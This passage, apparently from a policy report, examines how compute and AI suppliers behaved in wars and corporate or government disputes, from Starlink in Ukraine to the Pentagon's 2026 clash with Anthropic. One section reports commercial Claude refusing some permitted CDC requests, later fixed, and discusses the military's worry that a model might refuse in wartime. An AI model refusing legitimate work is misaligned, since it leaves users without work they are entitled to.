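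Some critics said that Microsoft had done far too little, since most of its business with the Israeli military continued and it had acted only when reporters forced it to. The cut-off came seven weeks after the story, but the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of publication, apparently planning to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said that the army had suffered no operational harm. If that is right, the cut-off mainly moved a client to a competitor that was less likely to object.

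Defenders of Israel could complain that Microsoft punished one side in a war on the basis of a newspaper story. Microsoft says its rule applies to every country, and a ban on mass surveillance is a sensible contract term. But Microsoft wrote the rule, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. A client could not know in advance whether it would lose one storage account or all its services.

### Starlink in Ukraine

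SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, has influenced fighting far more than any Microsoft product. It is relevant here because SpaceX decides in which areas its terminals can connect, and can change those areas from California in minutes.

Ukraine's digital minister asked Elon Musk for Starlink internet service on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded, and Musk switched it on within hours. Ukrainian troops soon depended on it to communicate, direct artillery and fly drones. SpaceX had chosen to help one side in a war, but it had no contract with Ukraine's armed forces that set out its obligations to them.

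Governments and other donors provided much of the money for Starlink's early service in Ukraine, although people often describe the service as a gift from Musk. In September 2022, SpaceX told the Pentagon in a letter obtained by CNN that it could not fund the service indefinitely. According to the company's own figures, governments and other donors had paid for all or part of about 85% of the roughly 20,000 terminals then in Ukraine, and for about 30% of the monthly connections. SpaceX wanted the Pentagon to take over the costs, which it estimated at nearly $400 million for the next year. Musk dropped the request after the letter became public. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, and Poland has also paid for a large share of the subscriptions.

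CNN reported that the Ukrainian army lost service on about 1,300 Starlink terminals in October 2022 because Ukraine could no longer pay the monthly bill of more than $3 million. The army had bought the terminals through a British supplier.

In the best-known refusal, Elon Musk turned down an urgent Ukrainian request to enable Starlink near Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014. Coverage there had never been on. In September 2022 Ukraine had sent explosive sea drones, guided through Starlink, towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Musk wrote that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He later said that American sanctions covering Crimea meant he needed government approval to activate the service there. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) first said that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the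 coast, and that the drones lost their connection and washed ashore, but Isaacson then corrected this account.

If sanctions barred the service, Musk had no decision to make unless the US government gave permission, whereas if he was worried about escalation, he was making foreign policy. Both explanations may be true, but there is no public sign that SpaceX asked for permission that night.

In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious episode. Three people familiar with the order said that Musk had told an engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region, as Ukrainian troops were advancing in the south. At least a hundred terminals lost service. A Ukrainian official said that drones lost contact, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying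 which parts were wrong. Musk had earlier written that he would never turn Starlink off in Ukraine. If the report is correct, Musk made the decision himself, as no law is known to have required it.

Neither episode changed the outcome of the campaign it interrupted. Ukraine recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson that November, and it attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with other sea drones in late October. The reporting supports the claim that losing Starlink stopped particular operations and caused delays. It can't show how many soldiers died because of the delay, or whether the encirclement would have worked with a connection.

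The clearest evidence of Starlink's military value comes from what happened when Russian forces lost access to it. Russian units had been using terminals smuggled through other countries, although SpaceX said it did no business with Russia. In early February 2026, working with Ukraine's defence ministry, SpaceX blocked every terminal in Ukraine that the ministry had not registered. Russian soldiers complained that their communications had collapsed. Later that month AFP, using maps from the Institute for the Study of War, calculated that Ukraine had retaken about 200 square kilometres in five days, its fastest gain in more than two years. The institute thought Ukraine was probably exploiting the block. However, Russia was also slowing down Telegram, a messaging app its own troops used, so losing Starlink was not their only communications problem.

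Starlink's owner has limited Ukraine's use of the service and cut off Russia's, so it is a poor example of any kind of neutrality. The American government has some influence over the service too. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off from Starlink while pressing it to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied this. Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to, so even a rumour of a cut-off gave it a reason to be cautious.

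### ICANN refuses

In the first week of the war, Ukraine asked the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, to cut Russia off. ICANN manages the master list of internet domains such as .com and .ru. When someone visits a Russian site, their computer may consult this list to find the servers that hold the .ru directory. If ICANN removed .ru from the list, stored copies of the old entry would expire within about two days, and most of the world could then no longer find Russian sites by name.

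On 28 February 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains and help shut down the servers in Russia that held copies of the internet's master list of domains. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later, saying that ICANN's mission was to keep the internet working, not to punish countries, and that it could not disconnect a domain on its own authority. RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, took a similar position. But Cogent and Lumen, two American companies that carry internet traffic, decided in March to stop serving Russian customers.

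ICANN's governance made refusal easier. Until 2016 it managed the list under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which could have given it unwelcome instructions. It now answers to engineers, businesses, civil society groups and governments. Governments can advise its board but can't give it orders. A controversial deletion would also need many people to cooperate, because a separate company publishes the list and twelve organisations in several countries run the main servers that distribute it.

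ICANN's narrow role probably mattered even more. ICANN has no scarce chips to allocate, and keeping .ru on the list took nothing away from Ukraine. National domains pay it voluntary contributions at most, so Russia could not offer it a lucrative contract or threaten its income. An army also gains very little from the list, since military systems can use numerical addresses instead. Removing .ru would have hurt mostly civilians, including Russians trying to read news from abroad that linked to Russian sites. It would also have encouraged other countries to build rival lists.

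All these features made neutrality easy to maintain, and nobody powerful was demanding that ICANN abandon it. The United States did not order ICANN to disconnect Russia. The closest thing to a legal test came when victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran, Syria and North Korea in American courts tried to seize those countries' domains from ICANN. The US government supported ICANN, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favour in 2016, largely because a seizure would harm so many third parties. ICANN is a Californian organisation subject to American sanctions law, so it might not have been able to stay neutral if the US government had opposed it.

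A compute provider could copy some of this. It could put a few basic services that everybody needs, such as letting clients log in and retrieve their data, under a separate body that no single government or investor controls. It could not do the same for its newest chips, which are too scarce to give to everyone.

### Drones over the data centres

Suppliers can also lose their neutrality because a combatant stops believing in it. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, objects struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Amazon soon confirmed that drones had hit two of its facilities there and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires did more damage. Amazon reported further disruption in Bahrain later that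 month.

Iranian media close to the Revolutionary Guards said the Bahrain site was targeted because such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. They also published lists of American technology companies whose offices and data centres in the region could be next. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud services to the US military. But nobody has published evidence that these particular buildings were doing military work, and the firms that reported problems were banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing app.

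Under the laws of war, an attacker may strike a civilian building only if the building makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that serves both an army and a hospital can meet this test, although the attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians. Iran's public explanation fell well short of showing that it had weighed this harm. In practice, a data centre's legal status does little to help its clients after a drone has hit it.

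The strikes weakened the case for Smith's idea of a technology Red Cross. An Emirati bank can have no part in a war and still lose its service because its provider sells to the Pentagon on another continent. Neither the bank nor Iran can see who else uses the data centre. A provider could put military clients in separate data centres and let inspectors confirm it, which would make an attack on the civilian ones harder to excuse. But few military clients would want to use the separate sites, because those would be the only clearly lawful targets.

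Continuity of service also depended on geography. Cloud companies divide a region into several zones, each with its own power and buildings, so that a fire or flood in one does not stop the others. The Emirati region had three zones, and the drones seriously impaired two. Amazon advised clients to move their work to other parts of the world. This was straightforward for companies with recent copies of their data elsewhere, but some banks and public bodies in the Gulf have to keep certain data inside the country. Ukraine had lifted its own restrictions a week before the invasion, so its ministries could already move their data abroad when the missiles arrived.

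## How suppliers behaved in contests over AI companies

Suppliers often have more at stake in power struggles at the AI companies they supply than Microsoft had in Ukraine. The best-documented struggle was at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later. Microsoft, OpenAI's main compute supplier and largest investor, had not promised to be neutral.

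### Five days at OpenAI

Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz. It had also built supercomputers for OpenAI. In return, it received a licence to sell OpenAI's technology and a say in "major decisions" that affected those sales, as Piedmont Exedra reported from a later trial. But it had no seat on the board, so it had no vote on who ran the company.

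- On Friday 17 November, the board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. It said publicly only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his post as chairman and resigned.
- On Saturday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers draw up papers for a new company that could take in people leaving OpenAI.
- On Sunday, talks about Altman's return failed and the board chose another interim chief executive. Late that night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.
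- On Monday, hundreds of employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Over 700 of about 770 eventually signed. The letter said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone.
- On Tuesday, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly offered to match their pay. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, left the board. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also lost his seat, although he had changed sides and signed the staff letter. Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct, but Meyer (2023) judged in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Microsoft had got almost everything it could want.

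### What Microsoft intended

Nadella testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk accused Microsoft of helping engineer a "coup" against OpenAI's board. Nadella said Altman's dismissal had surprised him and that he had tried to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue. He had also wanted to keep Altman's team from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

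He also claimed he had wanted to help the board regain control of its employees. Toner's testimony suggests that he did the opposite. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that she said the job offers "changed the calculus" for the board. The offers made the staff's threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

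Before Microsoft offered them jobs, the board could hope that most employees were bluffing about resigning. Anyone who resigned would have had to find a new job, and the team would probably have scattered. Microsoft's offer let them leave together, on the same pay, and keep working for Altman. The board then faced the prospect of controlling a company with almost no staff.

Both witnesses had reasons to slant their accounts. Toner might prefer to blame a giant company for her board's defeat, and Nadella was defending Microsoft against a claim for billions of dollars. But Nadella didn't deny making the offers, and his stated motive doesn't contradict what Toner said about their effect. The jury didn't settle the matter, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

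### Whether Microsoft decided the outcome

The simplest rival explanation is that the staff were loyal to Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says he returned after employees protested, and its summary of his return doesn't mention Microsoft. Nadella testified that he made his offers because employees were already planning to leave. If so, Microsoft strengthened a revolt it hadn't started. However, the staff published their letter after Nadella announced Altman's new job, and they cited Microsoft's assurance in it. Nobody knows how many would have signed without the prospect of a job at Microsoft.

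Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* puts the holdings revealed at the trial at around $30 billion for Brockman and about $7 billion for Sutskever, though OpenAI's valuation had risen roughly tenfold by the time of the trial. Admiration for Altman and a wish to sell shares were both reasons to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show which mattered more.

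Sutskever's behaviour fits neither motive neatly. He voted to dismiss Altman despite having a large stake. He testified that he later reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called the reversal "a Hail Mary".

The board also explained itself poorly. It had a report from Sutskever accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", but it gave the staff and the public no details that week. Lopatto (2026), reporting Toner's testimony, notes that the directors hadn't let Altman or Brockman tell their side and hadn't consulted Microsoft or any other investor. Nadella said he couldn't get a clear answer from them and suspected jealousy. On the Sunday morning, Scott told colleagues in a message published by Internal Tech Emails (2026) that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman. So when Microsoft's leaders were choosing a side, at least one of them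 saw the dismissal largely as a falling-out between colleagues.

The board's silence is probably the best explanation for why so few employees defended it. If it had published its evidence on the Friday, some employees might have stayed, and Microsoft would have found it more awkward to hire Altman. But even an unpopular board can hold out against staff who have no good alternative, and Microsoft's offer gave them one. The offer probably determined how quickly and completely the board gave in, but it would have had much less effect if the staff had been divided.

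### Compute, money and jobs

Microsoft is not publicly known to have threatened OpenAI's computing supply. It could have, since press reports at the time said that OpenAI had received only part of the $10 billion and that much of it came as cloud computing. The directors must have known how dependent they were, so an unspoken threat may have influenced them. But Toner's testimony was about the job offers.

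Microsoft's offer put pressure on OpenAI's board because Microsoft could hire the whole team, put Altman in charge, and supply the computing power and licensed technology the team needed to continue its work. Salesforce, a business software company, also offered that week to match the pay of OpenAI researchers who resigned, but there is no sign that this affected the negotiations. Google also had plenty of computing power, but it had no licence to OpenAI's models.

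Compute mattered mainly because it made Microsoft a credible place for OpenAI's researchers to move. An investor without data centres could have complained to the board but could not have given several hundred researchers the computing power to continue their work. A cloud company with no shares in OpenAI or licence to its technology could have hired them, but it would have had to rebuild their models and would have had less reason to intervene.

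Microsoft's investment gave it that reason. An internal memo from January 2023 set a target return of $92 billion. If Microsoft had counted on the full amount, a ten-percentage-point rise in the chance that OpenAI would collapse would have reduced its expected return by about $9 billion. Its licence gave it some protection. Nadella described that protection that week when he said Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them", though he told the court that he had been talking about the technology. He also testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company, according to Redmondmag's *Nadella Testimony Sharpens Focus on Microsoft's Role in OpenAI-Musk Showdown*.

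Microsoft's role in choosing OpenAI's new board is harder to defend. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others. He, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, discussed names in a text thread that included Altman. GeekWire found in an unredacted copy that Scott gave "a strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. OpenAI's current chairman pointed out that the outgoing directors formally appointed their successors, but Microsoft was still discussing with Altman, a party to the dispute, who should supervise him.

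Nadella said he had proposed mostly general business leaders for OpenAI's board because the company's problem was immature governance, not safety. He may have been right about the governance. Musk's lawyers argued that the old board had expertise in AI safety and that Nadella's choices served Microsoft's financial interests. Whatever his motive, a supplier with no shares would have had very little standing to object to a director.

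Microsoft kept OpenAI's service running throughout the dispute, which satisfied the narrow definition of continuity, but it still helped one side win. A provider in the invented republic could do the same by keeping both factions' accounts open while hiring away the assembly's engineers. None of the usual promises about supply would forbid this.

### Windsurf loses Claude

Microsoft wanted OpenAI to survive, but a supplier that competes with its client's owner may have the opposite interest. In spring 2025, news organisations reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the coding company Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with five days' notice.

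Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to keep it for customers it expected to work with for a long time. The shortage was probably real and explains why Anthropic had to ration Claude, but Anthropic gave Windsurf low priority because OpenAI was reportedly buying it.

Windsurf bought Claude capacity from other companies that hosted the model, but not enough for all its users. It also let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered Google's Gemini model at a discount. These alternatives kept the product working, but Windsurf had only five days to arrange them, and many programmers wanted Claude in particular.

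OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July, reportedly in part because OpenAI's contract would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of his researchers, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Anthropic restored access almost immediately. Windsurf had lost most of its direct supply for about six weeks because of the planned OpenAI purchase.

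### Cursor gets a deadline

Cursor had longer to prepare. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX agreed to buy the coding company for $60 billion to get a product that could compete with the coding tools of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave Cursor eleven weeks' notice, until 12 November.

OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service. It accused Twitter, which Musk had bought and later folded into SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract, and cited Musk's testimony that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI had trained its own models on OpenAI's output, a practice called distillation. OpenAI was more worried than usual because it was about to release Astra, a much more capable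 model.

Distillation is a serious concern for a model company, since a client can use the service to build a cheaper competitor. But OpenAI also had a commercial motive. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and made access to models a competitive weapon. OpenAI suggested its Codex extension to Cursor's users as one alternative.

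Users could also connect their own OpenAI accounts and pay OpenAI directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), this would work for chat but not for autocomplete or background agents. They could instead switch to another company's model inside Cursor. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic. He had a reason to play down the loss, but if the figure is right, most users would hardly have noticed. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less", according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026).

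In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". Cursor's contract did not commit OpenAI to neutrality. It let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership, so SpaceX's purchase of Cursor gave OpenAI the right to leave.

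On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off, without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers all the GPT-6 models, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their output, and that technical work by both companies had made this possible.

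Cursor thus kept the models it already had. The only part of the August decision that took effect was the refusal to supply new ones. Astra's release began in early September, so Cursor's standard service apparently went without it for about three months.

Musk still controlled SpaceX in December, and the past breaches OpenAI had complained about were still on the record. So either the new protections dealt with OpenAI's worry, or that worry was not its only reason for planning to cut off access. The limited cancellation period helps explain the August notice, because OpenAI would have lost bargaining power by waiting. Clubic also relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data centres. Neither company has confirmed this. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports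 that the companies also kept the price secret, so outsiders can't tell how much SpaceX paid to keep its access.

### What shares and rivalry do to neutrality

Anthropic reacted to the sale of Cursor to SpaceX in the opposite way from OpenAI. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised to increase the compute behind Claude in Cursor. He did so even though SpaceX competes with Anthropic too, and Anthropic had dropped Windsurf a year earlier over a rumoured sale to a competitor.

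Rivalry alone therefore doesn't predict a cut-off. Anthropic rented a huge data centre from SpaceX, so it could have lost far more in a quarrel over Cursor than Cursor's business was worth. Anthropic could also win over programmers who had been using OpenAI's models. OpenAI had no comparable dependence on SpaceX, and it had spent the spring in court against Musk. Two cases involving Anthropic can't prove that the lease made the difference, but a supplier is easier to trust when the client's owner can retaliate.

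That protection depends on who owns the client and can disappear when the client is sold. Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access although Windsurf had done nothing new, and Cursor was the same company the day after its sale. A client that expects a takeover needs a promise that survives a change of owner, covers new models, and gives it enough time to switch suppliers. Suppliers will resist the first two terms because they don't want to give their best work to a competitor, and OpenAI's complaint about distillation shows why. A stricter limit on training on the model's output would address that concern and harm the client less than cutting off its access.

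An equity stake gives the supplier a strong reason to keep the client in business, which makes a sudden cut-off less likely, but it also gives the supplier a reason to care who runs the client. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, which investors value at $852 billion. If a boardroom dispute threatened to change that value by 5%, Microsoft could gain or lose more than $11 billion, which is more than the $10 billion fee that served as SpaceX's bond to Cursor.

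An AI company could ask a supplier that owns shares in it to give up its influence over directors and not to offer jobs to the company's staff as a group during a dispute over control. The hiring restriction would have to be narrow, because competition law limits agreements between companies not to recruit each other's employees, and staff shouldn't lose the right to leave because their directors are fighting. Selling the shares would do more to reduce the supplier's temptation to take sides, but few AI companies could find another supplier willing to provide as much compute without a share of the profits.

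## How suppliers behaved when the US government was a party

In 2026 the US government had two disputes with Anthropic, the first about what the military could do with Claude and the second about an export control on two new models. The government had legal power over both Anthropic and the cloud companies Anthropic depended on. In the disputes over OpenAI, Windsurf and Cursor, no government told the suppliers what to do.

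### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, whose usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how this arrangement broke down.

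In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to add Claude to a new military AI platform. It asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

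On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from specified government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

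Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

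That evening, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, removed Claude from a shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to it. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within a week.

The government tried to stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic while demanding that the company keep serving the Pentagon. Hegseth said Anthropic would continue to do so for up to six months, and Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time. The war with Iran began the next day, and the Pentagon used Claude in it, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

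### A veto or a contract term

The military was reasonably worried that commanders cannot plan around a tool that its maker might withhold. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. The military would not want to wait for a company's answer once missiles were in the air.

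In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. It also wants decisions about war to stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, rather than with a company like Anthropic, whose leaders voters can't remove.

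Anthropic argued that a company may decide what it sells, especially when it knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. The two limits had applied throughout its work for the Pentagon. During that time, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a top-secret clearance.

The limits also gave Anthropic much less control than the word "veto" suggests, because they were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude, so it might not have known if the Pentagon had broken the terms. It also couldn't change a model or switch it off once it was running on the Pentagon's systems.

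A model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch many such refusals, but no test can cover every situation in a war.

These worries are a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which it could easily do, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. But the worries don't justify making a company that sells boots to the army stop using Claude for its accounts, as Hegseth's post would have required.

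### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. Section 3252 of the military code covers the Pentagon's most sensitive computer systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) is broader.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
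| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin's March injunction restored the situation that existed before 27 February. It did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and agencies could still lawfully change suppliers.

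The appeals court was less willing to interfere during a war. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during active fighting. Its refusal to intervene left the second designation in force. MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

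In August, Judge Lin's order found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied the company a fair process, and had exceeded its powers under section 3252. The Pentagon's four pages of written reasons were dated three days after the president and Hegseth had announced the bans. By then the government had backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after the military had installed it.

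The Pentagon's conduct made its fears harder to believe. On 4 March, two days after Michael wrote that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei new contract language and said they were "very close". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding security flaws. News reports said the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, had begun to use it.

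The appeals court reached the opposite result in September, partly because the laws differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that under section 3252 the risk must come from an "adversary", whereas FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The majority held it was enough that Anthropic's training of Claude could limit what the military did with it, even if Anthropic had no hostile intentions.

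The dissenting judge thought FASCSA did require malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The law firm adds that the majority relied on Claude's refusals at a government agency and on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin had considered an apparently similar complaint about an operation and found that an unnamed Anthropic executive had only questioned the use of Claude in conversation with a software vendor, that nobody had tried to stop it, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

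At a hearing in May, two of the three judges had also stressed how unpredictable AI is. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them, Neomi Rao, calling Claude "a fundamental black box". That description fits every large AI model. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other such models. Unpredictability therefore can't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic but bought from its competitors.

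The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, and the wording of the two laws can't explain that disagreement. Lin linked the bans to Anthropic's speech, based on their timing and on the announcements, in which Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric". The appeals court found no such causal link and attributed the exclusion to the failed contract talks. Lin's explanation fits the evidence better. Failed talks could explain why Anthropic lost a contract, but not why the government tried to cut it off from every company that worked with the military.

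In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

### The price of refusing

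If the September ruling stands, it will affect suppliers that have never argued with the Pentagon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a cloud company would become a supply-chain risk by saying it will close an account if the government doesn't pay its bills.

The same reasoning could apply to a provider that adopted the earlier proposal to stop serving anyone who takes office by force. If its policy made no exception for the United States, the Pentagon could say that the provider had reserved a right to withdraw critical technology. The provider could keep its promise and give up its defence business, but it might lose its biggest customer over a condition it never expected to use.

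MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a similar objection from 17 former officials who served in administrations of both parties. They argue that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. They also think the Pentagon found its reasons after it had decided.

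Anthropic told the California court that the full set of bans could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the dispute. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration, which does not deal with weapons.

These are Anthropic's own estimates, and it had a reason to make them large, but they give a rough idea of how much money a supplier can lose by refusing its host state. If refusing cost a provider $3 billion, the bond that keeps the provider neutral in the earlier model would have to be $6 billion larger, even if a third party held the bond where the winner couldn't take it.

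Anthropic was in a strong position to refuse the Pentagon's terms. It listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Most of its customers had no connection to the military, and parts of the government still wanted Mythos. A smaller supplier that depended on defence contracts would probably have accepted the terms before the first court hearing.

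By early October the Pentagon had said that it no longer used Anthropic's products and that it had removed them from Maven, its system for analysing intelligence and finding targets. Michael was more guarded on 20 November, when he was asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. He said it did not use Claude for "war activities", supply-chain work or the uses Anthropic refused to allow. His answer did not rule out other uses, such as finding flaws in the Pentagon's own software.

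### The cloud companies between them

Amazon, Google and Microsoft did business with both sides of this dispute. All three sell Claude, rent computing power to Anthropic and serve the US military. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic.

Hegseth's post, read literally, would have barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Renting out chips is a commercial activity, so any cloud company that wanted to keep its military contracts would have had to close Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic could have survived the loss of its government customers, but it couldn't have run Claude without chips.

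The cloud companies read the order more narrowly and kept selling Claude to civilian customers while excluding defence work. This was close to what the formal designation required. The letter Anthropic received on 4 March barred the company from procurements involving national security systems but contained no general ban on doing business with it. Lin later confirmed that section 3252 gives the defence secretary no power to impose such a ban.

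The suppliers behaved neutrally in some respects. Anthropic kept its computing power, the Pentagon kept its cloud services, and hospitals and banks kept access to Claude. None of the suppliers used the dispute as an excuse to drop Anthropic, although Google and Microsoft sell competing AI models.

But their financial interests explain the same behaviour at least as well. Obeying Hegseth's post in full would have lost the companies a very large client and reduced the value of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic. Ignoring the formal designation would have risked their defence contracts. By reading the order narrowly, they kept nearly all their income from both sides. A company that cared only about money would have done the same, so we can't tell from this episode whether any of the three would have protected Anthropic at a real cost to itself.

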